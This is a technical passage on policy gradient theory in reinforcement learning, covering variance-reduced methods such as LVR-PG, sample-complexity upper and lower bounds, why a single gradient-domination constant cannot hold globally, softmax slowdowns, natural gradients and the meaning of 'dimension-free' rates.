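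Defensive importance sampling, which Owen and Zhou published in 2000, removes the need for W. To compare an old policy with a new one, the agent flips a fair coin before each trajectory to decide which policy acts. The weight for either policy is the probability that this policy produces the trajectory, divided by the average of the two policies' probabilities. The weight never exceeds 2, however different the policies are.

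### Variance reduction step by step

Cesani and colleagues use this device in a family of algorithms called LVR-PG (loopless variance-reduced policy gradient). The agent keeps a running estimate u of the gradient and proceeds as follows.

1. Run N trajectories with the initial policy and compute u from them.
2. Update the parameters with u, and project them if they have to stay inside a set.
3. With a small probability pᵣ, discard u and compute a new one from N trajectories of the new policy.
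4. Otherwise, run a much smaller batch of B trajectories, flipping a fair coin each time to choose between the new policy and the old one. From this batch, compute the weighted gradient estimates g_new and g_old at both policies, and replace u by g_new + (1 − α)(u − g_old).
5. Return to step 2.

If α = 0, step 4 adds g_new − g_old to u, so the agent corrects its old estimate by the estimated change in the gradient. This correction has little noise when the policies are close, but the errors accumulate. A positive α gradually shrinks old errors, and the occasional refresh in step 3 removes them. On average, a fraction (1 − pᵣ)(1 − α)² of the old squared error remains after each update.

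Apart from the defensive weights, the method reduces to the older algorithms PAGE-PG when α = 0 and STORM-PG when pᵣ = 0. When pᵣ = 1, it is ordinary policy gradient with batch size N.

### Where the factor 1/ε goes

When the gap exceeds the slack by ε, the gradient's norm may be as small as ε/χ, so the error in the gradient estimate must be below roughly that size. This takes about Vχ²/ε² independently sampled trajectories, and plain policy gradient with large batches needs that many at each of its roughly 1/ε updates.

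LVR-PG uses a large batch of trajectories at the start and at rare refreshes, and a fixed number B at the other updates. It must take shorter steps because g_new − g_old is accurate only over short distances. Its step size is proportional to ε, whereas plain policy gradient with large batches could use 1/L, so the run takes about 1/(Bε²) updates. At B trajectories each, the total is of order ε⁻².

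Cesani and colleagues prove that J* − E[J(θ_K)] is at most the slack plus ε after

R²/ε² · [χ²/(1−γ)³ + χ³/(1−γ)⁴]

trajectories, up to logarithms and constants of the policy class, where R bounds the size of the rewards. This is a last-iterate guarantee. The proof tracks the sum of the excess gap and a multiple of the squared error in u, and shows that once this sum falls below ε, it stays there.

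The new bound is smaller than the ε⁻³ bound only at high precision. If the bounds on the rewards and on the policy's derivatives all equal 1, with γ = 0.9 and χ = 2, the maximum return is 10, and the explicit constants in the two theorems make the new bound smaller only when ε is below about 0.03. The new bound is about a third of the old one at ε = 0.01 and about a thirtieth at ε = 0.001.

The theorem assumes that ‖∇ log π‖ is bounded by a constant for every action, and that ∇ log π changes smoothly with θ on average over the policy's own actions. It does not need the constant W or a uniform bound on the second derivatives of log π. Softmax policies can meet both assumptions, but Gaussian policies with unbounded actions cannot, so the theorem does not cover the example that shows most clearly why defensive sampling is useful.

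Cesani and colleagues also state gradient domination in terms of the gradient mapping, so their guarantee still holds when the projection shortens a step. For Fisher-non-degenerate policies, where χ = G/μ_F, they drop the projection. Since the bound grows with χ³, halving μ_F multiplies it by eight. They measure the compatible approximation error on the current policy's states and actions, which an agent can observe. The slack is then κ√ε_bias/(1−γ), where κ is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's visit frequencies and the current policy's. They bound the average error before squaring, and squaring first would improve κ to √κ. In both cases, the agent cannot compute κ without knowing an optimal policy.

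### A limit for every algorithm

No way of using trajectories can improve the exponent 2 when ψ = 1. Cesani and colleagues show this with two nearly identical tasks. In each task, a process yields a reward of R per step until it stops. One of two actions raises the probability of continuing by a small amount δ, and the tasks differ in which action that is. The policy's single parameter is the probability of choosing the first action, restricted to [1/4, 3/4]. Gradient domination holds with χ = 4/3 and no slack.

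Favouring the wrong action costs at least Rδ/(32(1−γ)²). Setting this cost to 4ε makes δ equal to 128ε(1−γ)²/R. An algorithm with an expected gap of at most ε in both tasks must therefore find out which task it faces, and a difference of δ takes on the order of 1/δ² observations to detect. The result is

n ≥ R² / (262,144 · (1−γ)²ε²).

At γ = 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the probabilities of continuing are 0.889 and 0.902, and the bound is four trajectories, which is far too low to be a useful estimate. The bound does show that the number of trajectories must grow like 1/ε², and LVR-PG matches that growth up to logarithmic factors.

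The bound is consistent with the ε⁻¹ rate for noisy gradients at ψ = 2. The two tasks satisfy an inequality with ψ = 2 only if χ grows like 1/ε, so they are not a PL problem with a fixed constant.

The horizon factor remains unsettled. The lower bound grows as (1−γ)⁻² and the upper bound as (1−γ)⁻⁴, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the lower bound by 100 and the upper bound by 10,000. The proof of the upper bound multiplies the square roots of two quantities. The gradient variance contributes (1−γ)⁻³, and the constant that limits the noise in g_new − g_old contributes (1−γ)⁻⁵ because it involves the fifth moment of the trajectory length. A better estimate of either quantity would lower the upper bound, and constructing harder tasks might raise the lower bound.

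It is also unknown how the number of samples needed depends on χ, since both hard tasks have χ = 4/3. Masiha and colleagues describe a similar gap for coupled gradients in general. The best known upper bound contains a term L²χ^(4/ψ)ε^(−2/ψ) that remains even when the gradients are exact, and they do not know whether an algorithm can avoid it.

### Other ways below ε⁻³

Variance reduction was common before LVR-PG. SRVR-PG computes an accurate gradient with a large batch, corrects it recursively over a series of small batches, and then starts again. STORM-PG replaces the restarts with momentum. Their global guarantees required on the order of ε⁻³ samples and relied on the constant W. LVR-PG reduces the number of samples by a factor of 1/ε by applying gradient domination at every update, as in the last-iterate theorem.

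Fatkhullin, Barakat and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods*, avoid importance weights altogether. Their algorithm N-PG-IGT averages gradient estimates over time and moves a set distance in the direction of the average. An ordinary average would lag behind, since the older estimates belong to older policies. The algorithm therefore runs each trajectory with parameters extrapolated beyond the current ones,

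θ̃ₜ = θₜ + ((1−a)/a) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁),

where a is the weight of the newest estimate. If the gradient were a linear function of θ, the overshoot would cancel the lag exactly. The method needs only one trajectory per update and reaches ε⁻²·⁵ for the last iterate. It receives nothing but noisy gradients, and yet it beats the ε⁻³ limit of Masiha and colleagues. It can do so because it assumes that the second derivatives of the return change smoothly, and the hard chains have second derivatives that jump.

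HARPG, from the same paper, estimates the change in the gradient as the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, times the last step. An agent can estimate this product from a trajectory without storing the matrix, so memory use grows only linearly with the number of parameters. HARPG uses two trajectories per update and has a sample complexity of order ε⁻². ANPG, which Mondal and Aggarwal published in 2024, has the same rate. At each update, it solves a regression problem to approximate the natural gradient, which involves the Fisher matrix.

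| Method | Trajectories | Horizon factor | Guarantee | Hessian or Fisher information | Assumes bounded weight variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPOMDP | ε⁻³ | (1−γ)⁻⁵ | last iterate | no | no |
| SRVR-PG | ε⁻³ | (1−γ)⁻⁵·⁵ | average iterate | no | yes |
| STORM-PG | ε⁻³ | (1−γ)⁻¹² | average iterate | no | yes |
| N-PG-IGT | ε⁻²·⁵ | (1−γ)⁻⁷·⁵ | last iterate | no | no |
| HARPG | ε⁻² | (1−γ)⁻⁶ | last iterate | Hessian | no |
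| ANPG | ε⁻² | not compared | average iterate | Fisher | no |
| LVR-PG | ε⁻² | (1−γ)⁻⁴ | last iterate | no | no |

The table omits logarithms and treats χ, μ_F and W as fixed. The sources disagree on two entries. Fatkhullin and colleagues describe the guarantees for SRVR-PG and STORM-PG as best-iterate. Cesani and colleagues list smooth second derivatives among the assumptions of HARPG, but Fatkhullin and colleagues do not.

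### What the experiments test

Cesani and colleagues compared LVR-PG with GPOMDP and N-PG-IGT on four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and making a swimmer, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper move forward. The policies were small neural networks. The table gives the normalized area under the learning curve, roughly the average return over training, with standard errors over five runs. The hybrid uses both momentum and refreshes.

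| Task | GPOMDP | N-PG-IGT | Defensive STORM-PG | Defensive PAGE-PG | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 396 ± 35 | 380 ± 39 | 482 ± 8 | 417 ± 38 | 482 ± 5 |
| Swimmer | 24 ± 6 | 26 ± 1 | 41 ± 8 | 26 ± 5 | 34 ± 13 |
| HalfCheetah | 13 ± 30 | 88 ± 23 | 106 ± 52 | 24 ± 33 | 56 ± 42 |
| Hopper | 202 ± 22 | 369 ± 24 | 370 ± 90 | 234 ± 28 | 309 ± 45 |

Defensive STORM-PG had a higher average than GPOMDP on all four tasks. Its lead over N-PG-IGT was clearest on CartPole. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the difference was much smaller than the noise. N-PG-IGT learned faster at first on Swimmer but then stopped improving at a return of about 27.

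These runs were far from the theorem's conditions. They used Adam and trajectories of fixed length, and the three locomotion tasks used Gaussian policies. The largest departure is in α, which the theorem makes proportional to Bε². With the constants from the earlier comparison, batches of five, and a target gap of 1 (a tenth of the maximum return), α would be about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The experiments used 0.9, so each update kept only a tenth of the past correction, and the estimate came almost entirely from the latest small batch.

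Smaller values of α did worse on CartPole, where the maximum return is 500. Defensive STORM-PG with α = 0.1 failed to solve the task. A hybrid with α = 0.01 and a refresh probability of 0.05, the combination closest to the theory, ended with an average return of 9.3. Raising the refresh probability to 0.5 increased the return to 500, but then half of the updates used full batches of 50 trajectories instead of small batches of 5. Much of the advantage over GPOMDP may therefore come from making more updates with smaller batches rather than from variance reduction.

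In a separate test on CartPole, gradients varied less under defensive STORM-PG than under GPOMDP for much of training. The test measured the spread of single-trajectory gradients at whatever policy each algorithm had reached. The theorem bounds the error of the running estimate u, which the test did not measure.

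## Why the domination constant cannot be uniform

The rates in the last two sections assume a single χ that is valid at every θ. No such χ exists for the slot machine, and softmax is not the only cause. If rewards are bounded and the policy's parameters can take any real values, a single χ exists only when every policy in the class already meets the guarantee the inequality is supposed to provide.

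The theorem of Masiha and colleagues mentioned earlier covers the case without slack. If J is L-smooth and bounded above on the whole parameter space R^d, and satisfies the inequality there with ψ < 2 and one finite χ, then J is constant.

### Following the gradient towards worse policies

Convergence proofs follow the gradient uphill, and this proof follows it downhill. Start at any θ₀ with a positive gap u₀ and let the parameters move continuously against the gradient, θ′(t) = −∇J(θ(t)). By the chain rule, the gap u(t) grows at the rate ‖∇J‖². Gradient domination gives a lower bound on the length of the gradient, so

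u′ ≥ (u/χ)^(2/ψ).

As the gap grows, the inequality requires a larger gradient, which makes the gap grow faster. With ψ = 1, the condition is u′ ≥ u²/χ², so 1/u falls at a rate of at least 1/χ². Since 1/u starts at 1/u₀, it would reach zero, and the gap would become infinite, by time χ²/u₀. With χ = 10 and u₀ = 0.5, this time is 200. For any other ψ below 2, the power 2/ψ is also above 1, so the gap again becomes infinite in finite time.

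The parameters move at a speed equal to the gradient's length. By smoothness, the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, so its length grows at most like e^(Lt). The gap therefore stays finite at all times, which contradicts the claim that it becomes infinite in finite time. So no θ₀ with a positive gap exists.

The theorem does not apply to J(θ) = −θ⁴, which satisfies the inequality on the whole line with ψ = 4/3. Its gradient changes faster and faster as |θ| grows, so no finite L exists. The downhill gradient flow from θ = 1 reaches infinity at time 1/8. Near an optimum, a smooth function can satisfy the inequality with ψ < 2. The obstruction arises only when one χ has to work arbitrarily far away.

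With ψ = 2, the condition becomes u′ ≥ u/χ, so the gap must grow exponentially. Smoothness allows this, as in the example J(θ) = −θ².

### Bounded returns and slack

Two extensions make the result relevant to policy gradient methods. Both follow from the proof above by short derivations, but Masiha and colleagues do not state them.

The first concerns bounded returns. If every reward lies between −R and R, no gap exceeds 2R/(1−γ). But along the downhill path the gap never falls below u₀, so it grows at a rate of at least (u₀/χ)^(2/ψ) > 0 and would eventually exceed that bound. This argument also works for ψ = 2, so a bounded return on R^d cannot satisfy the PL condition with a single χ unless it is constant. The argument does not need the constant L. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path covers a distance of at most √(2Rt/(1−γ)) by time t, so it cannot diverge in finite time.

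The second extension adds a slack β to the gradient domination inequality. Let v = u − β be the part of the gap above the slack. Wherever v is positive, the gradient norm is at least (v/χ)^(1/ψ), so v obeys the same growth condition as u did. Hence v is never positive, and every policy in the class has a gap of at most β. Conversely, the inequality holds trivially if β is at least the largest gap in the class. For bounded rewards and unrestricted parameters, the smallest valid slack is therefore the largest gap of any policy, however large χ is.

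For Fisher-non-degenerate policies, β equals √ε_bias/(1−γ), where ε_bias is the compatible approximation error. If the assumptions behind this formula hold on all of R^d, ε_bias must be at least (1−γ)² times the square of the largest optimality gap. For γ = 0.99 and a largest gap of 50, this lower bound is 0.25. Under these assumptions, the usual claim that ε_bias is small for rich policy classes is false unless every policy in the class has a small gap.

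A one-step task shows where the error comes from. Let the reward be exp(−a²/2) and let the policy be Gaussian with mean θ and standard deviation 1. The Fisher matrix is 1 at every θ, so it never degenerates. The return is 0.707·exp(−θ²/4), which is largest at θ = 0. At θ = 10, the gap to the maximum return is 0.707 and the gradient's magnitude is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The fit to the advantage is proportional to the gradient, so it is practically zero. But the advantage, averaged over the best policy's actions, equals the gap, so the fit misses nearly all of it and √ε_bias is at least 0.707.

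### Theorems that assume unrestricted parameters

Montenegro and colleagues state their last-iterate theorem for bounded rewards and, for simplicity, for parameters that range over all of R^d. They assume gradient domination with ψ = 1 and the same χ for every θ. Under these assumptions every policy is already within β of the best return, so the theorem as stated is correct but guarantees only a gap of β + ε, which holds before training starts. Their formula for the number of trajectories is consistent with this, since it contains the logarithm of max{0, J* − J(θ₀) − β}/ε, and the maximum is zero for every starting policy.

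They also suggest handling a restricted parameter set by mapping every point outside the set to a point inside and letting the policy use that point. This defines the return on all of R^d again, so the same conclusion follows. On the slot machine, suppose that the difference θ₁ − θ₂ has no further effect outside the interval from −4.6 to 4.6. Below −4.6 the return is constant at 0.01, so the gradient is zero, while the gap to the best policy in the set is 0.98.

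The same objection applies to the result of Cesani and colleagues for Fisher-non-degenerate policies when they drop the projection. When ψ < 2, it also applies to a 2022 analysis of stochastic gradient descent by Fatkhullin and others, because that analysis assumes the inequality globally.

The rates still hold if one χ is valid at every policy the run visits, because each step of the recursion uses the inequality only at the current policy. For sampled gradients, it remains to be proved that the run stays where one χ is valid, as noted in the previous section.

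### The slot machine with one parameter

To see how slow training can be when χ varies, we can give the slot-machine policy a single parameter θ, equal to the earlier difference θ₁ − θ₂. The policy then pulls the better arm with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient is p(1−p), and the ratio of the gap to the gradient is 1/p.

Under gradient flow, θ grows at the rate p(1−p) and p grows at the rate p²(1−p)². The time to get from one value of p to another is the difference between the values of

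1/(1−p) − 1/p + 2·log(p/(1−p))

at the two points. The expression is 0 at p = 0.5, −108 at p = 0.01 and −1,013 at p = 0.001. Reaching p = 0.5 therefore takes about 108 time units from 0.01 and about 1,013 from 0.001. With a step size of 0.4, this is roughly 270 and 2,530 updates. Most of the time passes with almost no visible progress. Halfway through the run from 0.01, p is still only 0.021.

By symmetry, getting from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 also takes 108 time units. The gradient has the same norm at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.99, but the gap is 0.99 at p = 0.01 and only 0.01 at p = 0.99.

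A run that starts with equal probabilities avoids the slow region, since exact gradient steps never lower p. But this may not hold in general, and slow convergence may have causes other than a badly chosen starting policy.

### A chain in which the right action becomes rare

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show that this hope is wrong for tasks with many states. Their agent has exact gradients, its trajectories start from every state with equal probability, and its first policy gives equal probability to every action. The distribution mismatch coefficient is then at most |S|, the number of states. For every γ above 0.96 and every sufficiently large |S|, they construct a task with at most three actions per state in which softmax policy gradient needs at least

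(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates before the gap, averaged over starting states, falls to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and the step size η is below (1−γ)²/5. The horizon 1/(1−γ) appears in an exponent of an exponent.

The task is a chain of key states in which the agent should always choose the action a₁, which leads down the chain to a reward at the end. In key state s, the agent can also choose a₀, which ends the task with a moderate reward, or a₂, which pays slightly less than a₀ and has a tiny chance of continuing further down the chain. With γ = 0.99 and s = 5, always choosing a₁ is worth 0.904, and a₀ is worth about 0.480. But until the policy has learned to act well in state 4, a₁ is worth at most 0.477, which is less than a₀.

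The gradient therefore lowers the probability of a₁ in state 5 until the policy learns state 4. Once the policy has learned state 3, a₂ becomes slightly better than a₀, and the probability of a₁ falls further as a₂ gains. When the policy learns state 4, a₁ becomes by far the best action in state 5, but the policy almost never takes it. The derivative for a₁ is proportional to its probability, as on the slot machine, so that probability recovers slowly. The policy cannot learn state 6 until it has learned state 5, and the probability of a₁ in state 6 keeps falling in the meantime.

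Li and colleagues prove that if state s − 2 takes T updates to learn, state s takes at least on the order of T^1.5. At γ = 0.99 the chain can have up to about 18 key states, so the exponent is applied eight times. If the first states take 10¹² updates, the last take at least about 10³⁰⁷, ignoring constants.

The starting value is large because the task has many copies of the first two states. With a uniform starting distribution, a trajectory starts in any given copy with probability 1/|S|, so each copy's gradient is small and learning takes at least |S|/η updates.

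The theorem requires |S| to be at least a constant times (1−γ)⁻⁶, a factor that equals 10¹² at γ = 0.99, and Li and colleagues do not give values for the constants. The task is also easy for other algorithms, such as value iteration, which computes the best value of each state from the values of its successors and solves the task in at most |S| exact steps. The bound describes one algorithm on a worst-case task, so it is not evidence that typical tasks behave this way.

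The chain example is consistent with the 1/ε rate that Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved for softmax policies in 2020. Their bound contains the inverse square of the smallest probability that the policy gives to an optimal action during the run, and in the chain this probability becomes extremely small. The 1/ε order is correct, but its constant can exceed any practical number of iterations.

### Restricting the parameters or the region

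The proof requires that the downhill path be unrestricted. One remedy is to confine the parameters to a bounded set, which blocks the path, and to use the gradient mapping so that the inequality still makes sense at the boundary. In the slot machine example, we don't know in advance which arm is better, so the limits must be symmetric. If θ stays between −4.6 and 4.6, p stays between 0.01 and 0.99, and χ = 100 works throughout that range.

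However, the best policy in the set now has a gap of 0.01. For a general target ε, the limits must allow p to reach 1 − ε, which makes χ about 1/ε. The last-iterate bound of Montenegro and colleagues on the number of trajectories, which grows as χ⁴/ε³, then grows as ε⁻⁷. A bounded set also helps only if it contains no suboptimal stationary points, as the two-peaked return from an earlier section shows.

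For their lower bounds, Masiha and colleagues require the inequality to hold only in the region where the return is at least as high as at the starting point. This restriction also rules out the downhill path. A run with exact gradients and a small enough step size never leaves that region.

Here χ depends on where training starts. For the slot machine it is 1/p₀, with p₀ the initial probability of the better arm. In the chain, the region contains every policy that the run visits, including those that almost never choose a₁, so χ must be enormous. With step size 1/L, the gap after K updates is at most 2Lχ²/K, so if a run takes T updates to bring the gap down to g, then χ is at least √(gT/(2L)).

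A sampled gradient step can also take the policy out of the region. Weissmann and colleagues control this by starting close to the optimum and taking small steps. A weaker alternative is to drop the comparison with the global optimum. Masiha and colleagues note that if the inequality holds near one group of local optima, with the gap measured from their return, the same rates describe convergence to that group as long as the run stays nearby. The guarantee covers only those optima, which may be far from the best policy.

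### Entropy bonuses and natural gradients

An entropy bonus gives an inequality with ψ = 2, but its constant still depends on θ. With finitely many actions the entropy is bounded, so the regularized return is bounded too, and by the flow argument no single χ can work for all softmax parameters.

The bonus also helps little when the policy starts badly. With weight τ, the gradient on the one-parameter slot machine becomes p(1−p)(1 − τθ). At p = 0.001, θ is about −6.9, so a bonus with τ = 0.1 makes the gradient about 1.7 times as large, which is still very small.

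The natural gradient divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which is p(1−p) on this slot machine. This cancels the p(1−p) factor in the gradient, so θ rises at a constant rate of 1. The table gives the time gradient flow takes to reach p = 0.5.

| Starting p | Plain gradient | Entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 81 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 640 | 6.9 |

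For tabular softmax policies with exact natural gradients, Agarwal and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/((1−γ)²ε) updates are enough to come within ε of the optimal value. The bound does not depend on the smallest action probability or the number of states, and Li and colleagues contrast it with their own lower bound.

Natural gradients have two drawbacks. The Fisher matrix has one row and one column per parameter, so for a network with ten million weights it has 10¹⁴ entries, and practical methods have to approximate its effect. Dividing by a small Fisher information also magnifies sampling noise. If the worse arm gives a reward of 0.5 and the policy already pulls the better arm with probability 0.99, a single pull of the worse arm gives a natural gradient estimate of −50. With a step size of 0.4, this one update lowers θ from 4.6 to −15.4 and the probability of pulling the better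 arm to 2 × 10⁻⁷, even though the estimate is correct on average.

### Training one stage at a time

In the chain, the probability of a₁ falls because policy gradient trains every state at once, so states early in the path learn from the bad behavior of later ones. Dynamic policy gradient instead trains backward from the last step. It first trains and stores a policy for a one-step task. It then adds a step at the beginning and trains a new policy for that step only, while the stored policy takes the remaining action. It repeats this until the task is long enough that discounting makes any later rewards negligible.

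Each stage is a one-step problem, because the stored policies determine everything that happens after the first action. With exact gradients and equal initial probabilities, the constant in the convergence bound for such a problem depends on the number of actions, not on an unknown smallest probability. In the chain, the stored policies already act well further down, so a₁ looks best from the start of the stage that matters.

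Klein, Weissmann and Döring (*Beyond Stationarity*, 2024) analyze this method for tasks that last exactly H steps, where the best action can depend on the time, so the agent needs a policy for each step. The bound grows as H⁵ when all the policies are trained together and as H³ when they are trained backwards from the last step. The H⁵ bound also contains the inverse square of the smallest probability given to a best action during the run, and that probability may depend on H. The backward method can also use fewer updates for the last steps of the task, because less reward remains to be earned there and the smoothness constant is therefore smaller.

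*Structure Matters* (Klein, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to discounted tasks without a fixed end. With exact gradients and softmax tables, the total number of updates is at most of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε), up to a logarithm and factors for the number of actions and the starting distribution. For a task with three actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.15 and a uniform starting distribution, the explicit bound is about 3.7 × 10¹² times the number of states. This bound is very large, but it is polynomial in the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), unlike the lower bound for ordinary softmax policy gradient.

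The agent has to store one policy for each of the roughly 1,300 stages in this example. At the end it keeps only the last policy it trained and uses it at every step, which adds another factor of 1/(1−γ) to the bound. Klein and colleagues also propose a version that replaces the stored policies with a learned estimate of Q, but they have no convergence proof for it.

The guarantee for sampled gradients is much weaker. The number of trajectories grows as ε⁻⁸ and as the eighteenth power of the number of actions, though Klein and colleagues do not expect these rates to be tight. In a small experiment with 2,000 runs per method, ordinary policy gradient reached a gap below 0.01 in only about 80% of runs, because it tended to settle early on actions that had happened to give high rewards. The stage-by-stage method performed similarly for the first 400 interactions with the environment and better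 after that. Klein and colleagues chose a task known to cause this problem and expect ordinary policy gradient to do at least as well on simpler tasks.

### Replacing the softmax

Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, change the formula that turns parameters into probabilities. They define the policy in each state as the distribution ν that maximizes

Σₐ ν(a)θ(s, a) − D(ν‖π_ref),

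where π_ref is a fixed reference policy that gives every action positive probability, and D measures how far ν is from it. Each choice of D gives a different policy class, which they call an f-softargmax. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the result is the softmax. They also subtract λ·D from the reward at every step, using the same D. This generalizes the entropy bonus, and λ plays the role of τ.

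Another choice is the Tsallis divergence with a parameter α between 0 and 1. As a probability approaches zero, the gradient of this penalty grows like a power of 1/probability, while the gradient of the entropy penalty used with softmax grows only like the logarithm of 1/probability. With Tsallis, making any probability extremely small therefore does not help maximize the regularized return.

Labbi and colleagues combine regularization with a restricted region that the algorithm itself enforces. After each gradient step, the algorithm takes any action whose probability has dropped below half of a certain threshold, raises that probability to the threshold, and subtracts the difference from the action that is most likely relative to π_ref. They prove that this correction never lowers the regularized return, provided that the initial-state distribution gives every state positive probability.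 The correction keeps the run in a region where a single χ is valid and the PL condition holds, so no separate proof is needed that a noisy run stays inside.

The rule's usefulness depends on the size of the threshold. In an example with two actions of reference probability 1/2, ten equally likely starting states, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ with softmax and entropy, but about 10⁻¹⁰ with Tsallis and α = 0.5. Since χ grows as a power of the inverse threshold, it is exponentially large with softmax and entropy and polynomial with Tsallis.

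The result is a last-iterate guarantee for sampled gradients in which every constant is explicit, and Labbi and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind for tabular policies without preconditioning (rescaling the gradient, as the natural gradient does). To obtain a gap of ε in the original return, they make λ proportional to ε. For softmax with entropy, the bound on the number of environment steps then contains

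exp( |log π_min| / (ε(1−γ)³ρ_min) ),

where π_min is a lower bound on the reference probabilities and ρ_min is the smallest probability of any starting state. For Tsallis, a power replaces the exponential.

A polynomial bound can still be too large to be practical. In the example above, with a target gap of ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, the Tsallis bound is about 10⁸⁶ environment steps at α = 0.5, and the softmax bound exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰. Labbi and colleagues' best rate is ε⁻¹², which requires α to be close to 11/(2·log(1/ε)). This formula is a guide only for very small ε, since at ε = 0.01 it gives α = 1.19, outside the allowed range. The guarantee covers only tabular policies with one parameter per state and action, and for most choices of D the algorithm must solve a one-dimensional equation in each state to compute the policy.

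They also tested the idea in PPO, replacing both the softmax and the entropy bonus with their Tsallis versions. On CartPole with noise added to the rewards, values of α below 1 did better than standard PPO, and the advantage grew with the noise. The other test was DeepSea, a grid in which the agent earns the reward only if it chooses the right action at all L steps. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability 2^(−L), about 10⁻¹⁵ for L = 50. On the largest grids, α = 0.7 learned fastest and reached the highest returns, but no value of α was best everywhere. The curves average 25 runs and use the best step size and λ for each α. The experiments show that the Tsallis version can work with an algorithm used in practice, but they do not test the theorem's rates, because the theorem does not cover PPO with neural networks.

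## What "dimension-free" means and where dimension remains

The guarantees for general policies, from the last-iterate theorem to LVR-PG, contain χ, L, V and the horizon, but not the number of states or actions. In their 2024 paper on constrained problems, Montenegro and colleagues call their result "completely dimension-free". They define the term in a footnote to mean that the rates "do not depend on the cardinality of the state and/or action spaces", which is the number of states or actions. This definition does not cover the length of the action vector (one entry per motor, say) or the number of policy parameters, and both can be large. The table gives rough sizes for three problems.

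| | Slot machine | Robot arm with a small neural network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1 | infinitely many | every text the model can read at once |
| Actions | 2 | infinitely many | about 50,000 word pieces |
| Entries in the action vector | none | 6 | none |
| Policy parameters | 2 | 10,000 | 7 billion |

The order notation in the constrained theorem shows only the target accuracy and a regularization weight. The omitted constants contain everything else, including any effect of the number of parameters.

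### Natural policy gradient

Agarwal and colleagues used the phrase in 2019 for natural policy gradient with exact gradients and softmax tables. In that setting the method multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its advantage:

πₜ₊₁(a|s) = πₜ(a|s) · exp(ηA(s, a)/(1−γ)) / Zₜ(s),

where Zₜ(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The inverse Fisher matrix cancels the visit frequency d(s) and the probability π(a|s) in the plain gradient, so a rarely visited state learns as fast as any other.

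The proof takes logarithms of the update to express the advantage, and inserts the result into the performance difference lemma. With E* for the average over the states that the optimal policy visits, the gap at update t becomes

(1/η) · E*[ KL(π*‖πₜ) − KL(π*‖πₜ₊₁) + log Zₜ ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When we add up the gaps over T updates, the KL terms telescope and leave at most KL(π*‖π₀), which is at most log|A| if the run starts from equal probabilities. The log Zₜ terms add up to at most a constant multiple of the total improvement in the return. The return never falls, so the last gap is no larger than the average gap, and for rewards between 0 and 1

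J* − J(θ_T) ≤ log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T).

The proof uses the same average E* throughout and never replaces it with an average over the current policy's states, so the distribution mismatch coefficient M does not appear. With η ≥ (1−γ)² log|A|, the method needs at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates. The number of actions affects only the step-size condition, and only logarithmically. For a million actions and γ = 0.9, η must be at least 0.14, and it has no upper limit.

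For projected gradient ascent on a table of probabilities, the same paper proves a bound of

64γ|S||A|M² / ((1−γ)⁶ε²)

updates. With 100 states, four actions, M = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10¹⁴, compared with 2,000 for natural policy gradient.

The comparison counts updates, but each natural policy gradient update requires the exact advantage of every action in every state. With a million states and ten actions, that is ten million numbers, and computing them requires solving a system of a million equations. Classical policy iteration uses the same information and is dimension-free in the same sense. Each of its updates multiplies the worst gap over all states by at most γ, so 44 updates are enough in the example.

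Xiao extends the bound of 2/((1−γ)²ε) to a whole family of methods called policy mirror descent, which measure the distance between successive policies in different ways. The same paper shows how easily the other quantities come back. If the step size grows by a factor 1/γ at every update, the number of updates is at most

M/(1−γ) · log(2/((1−γ)ε)).

This grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, but is proportional to M. When an agent estimates Q by simulation instead of computing it, the number of samples is of order |S||A|M³/((1−γ)⁸ε²), which again depends on the numbers of states and actions.

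### The same rate with its constants written out

The rate for natural policy gradient does not depend explicitly on the number of states or actions because of the method's update rule. The rates in the theorems based on gradient domination do not because the proofs use only L, V, χ and the slack to describe the problem. The number of states can therefore affect these bounds only through those constants.

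Projected gradient ascent illustrates this. With exact gradients and ψ = 1, the number of updates is of order Lχ²/ε. For a table of probabilities, L is 2γ|A|/(1−γ)³ and χ is 2√(2|S|) · M/(1−γ), so

Lχ² = 16γ|S||A|M² / (1−γ)⁵.

Dividing Lχ² by ε gives the order of the tabular rate that Xiao proves for this method. The "dimension-free" bound Lχ²/ε is therefore the same as the tabular bound, except that the tabular bound has its constants written out.

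A second example shows that the number of samples can grow with dimension even when the number of updates does not. There are n slot machines, each with its own two softmax parameters, and each trajectory is one pull on a machine chosen at random. The first arm always pays 1 and the second pays nothing. Among policies that choose the better arm with probability at least 1/2 on every machine, the smallest valid χ is √(2n). It is about 1.4 for one machine and 141 for 10,000, although the mismatch coefficient is 1 throughout. The smoothness constant L shrinks like 1/n, because each machine contributes only 1/n of the return, and V stays below 0.3. Hence Lχ² does not depend on n, and neither does the number of exact updates. But χ⁴LV, which determines the number of trajectories in the last-iterate theorem, grows in proportion to n, as expected, since each trajectory gives information about only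 one machine.

If one pair of parameters controls all the machines, the problem is again a single slot machine, and χ is 1.4 for any n, even infinite. In this family, the guarantee is independent of the number of states only when the policy shares parameters between states, and sharing works here because the same arm is best on every machine.

### Why the distinction still matters

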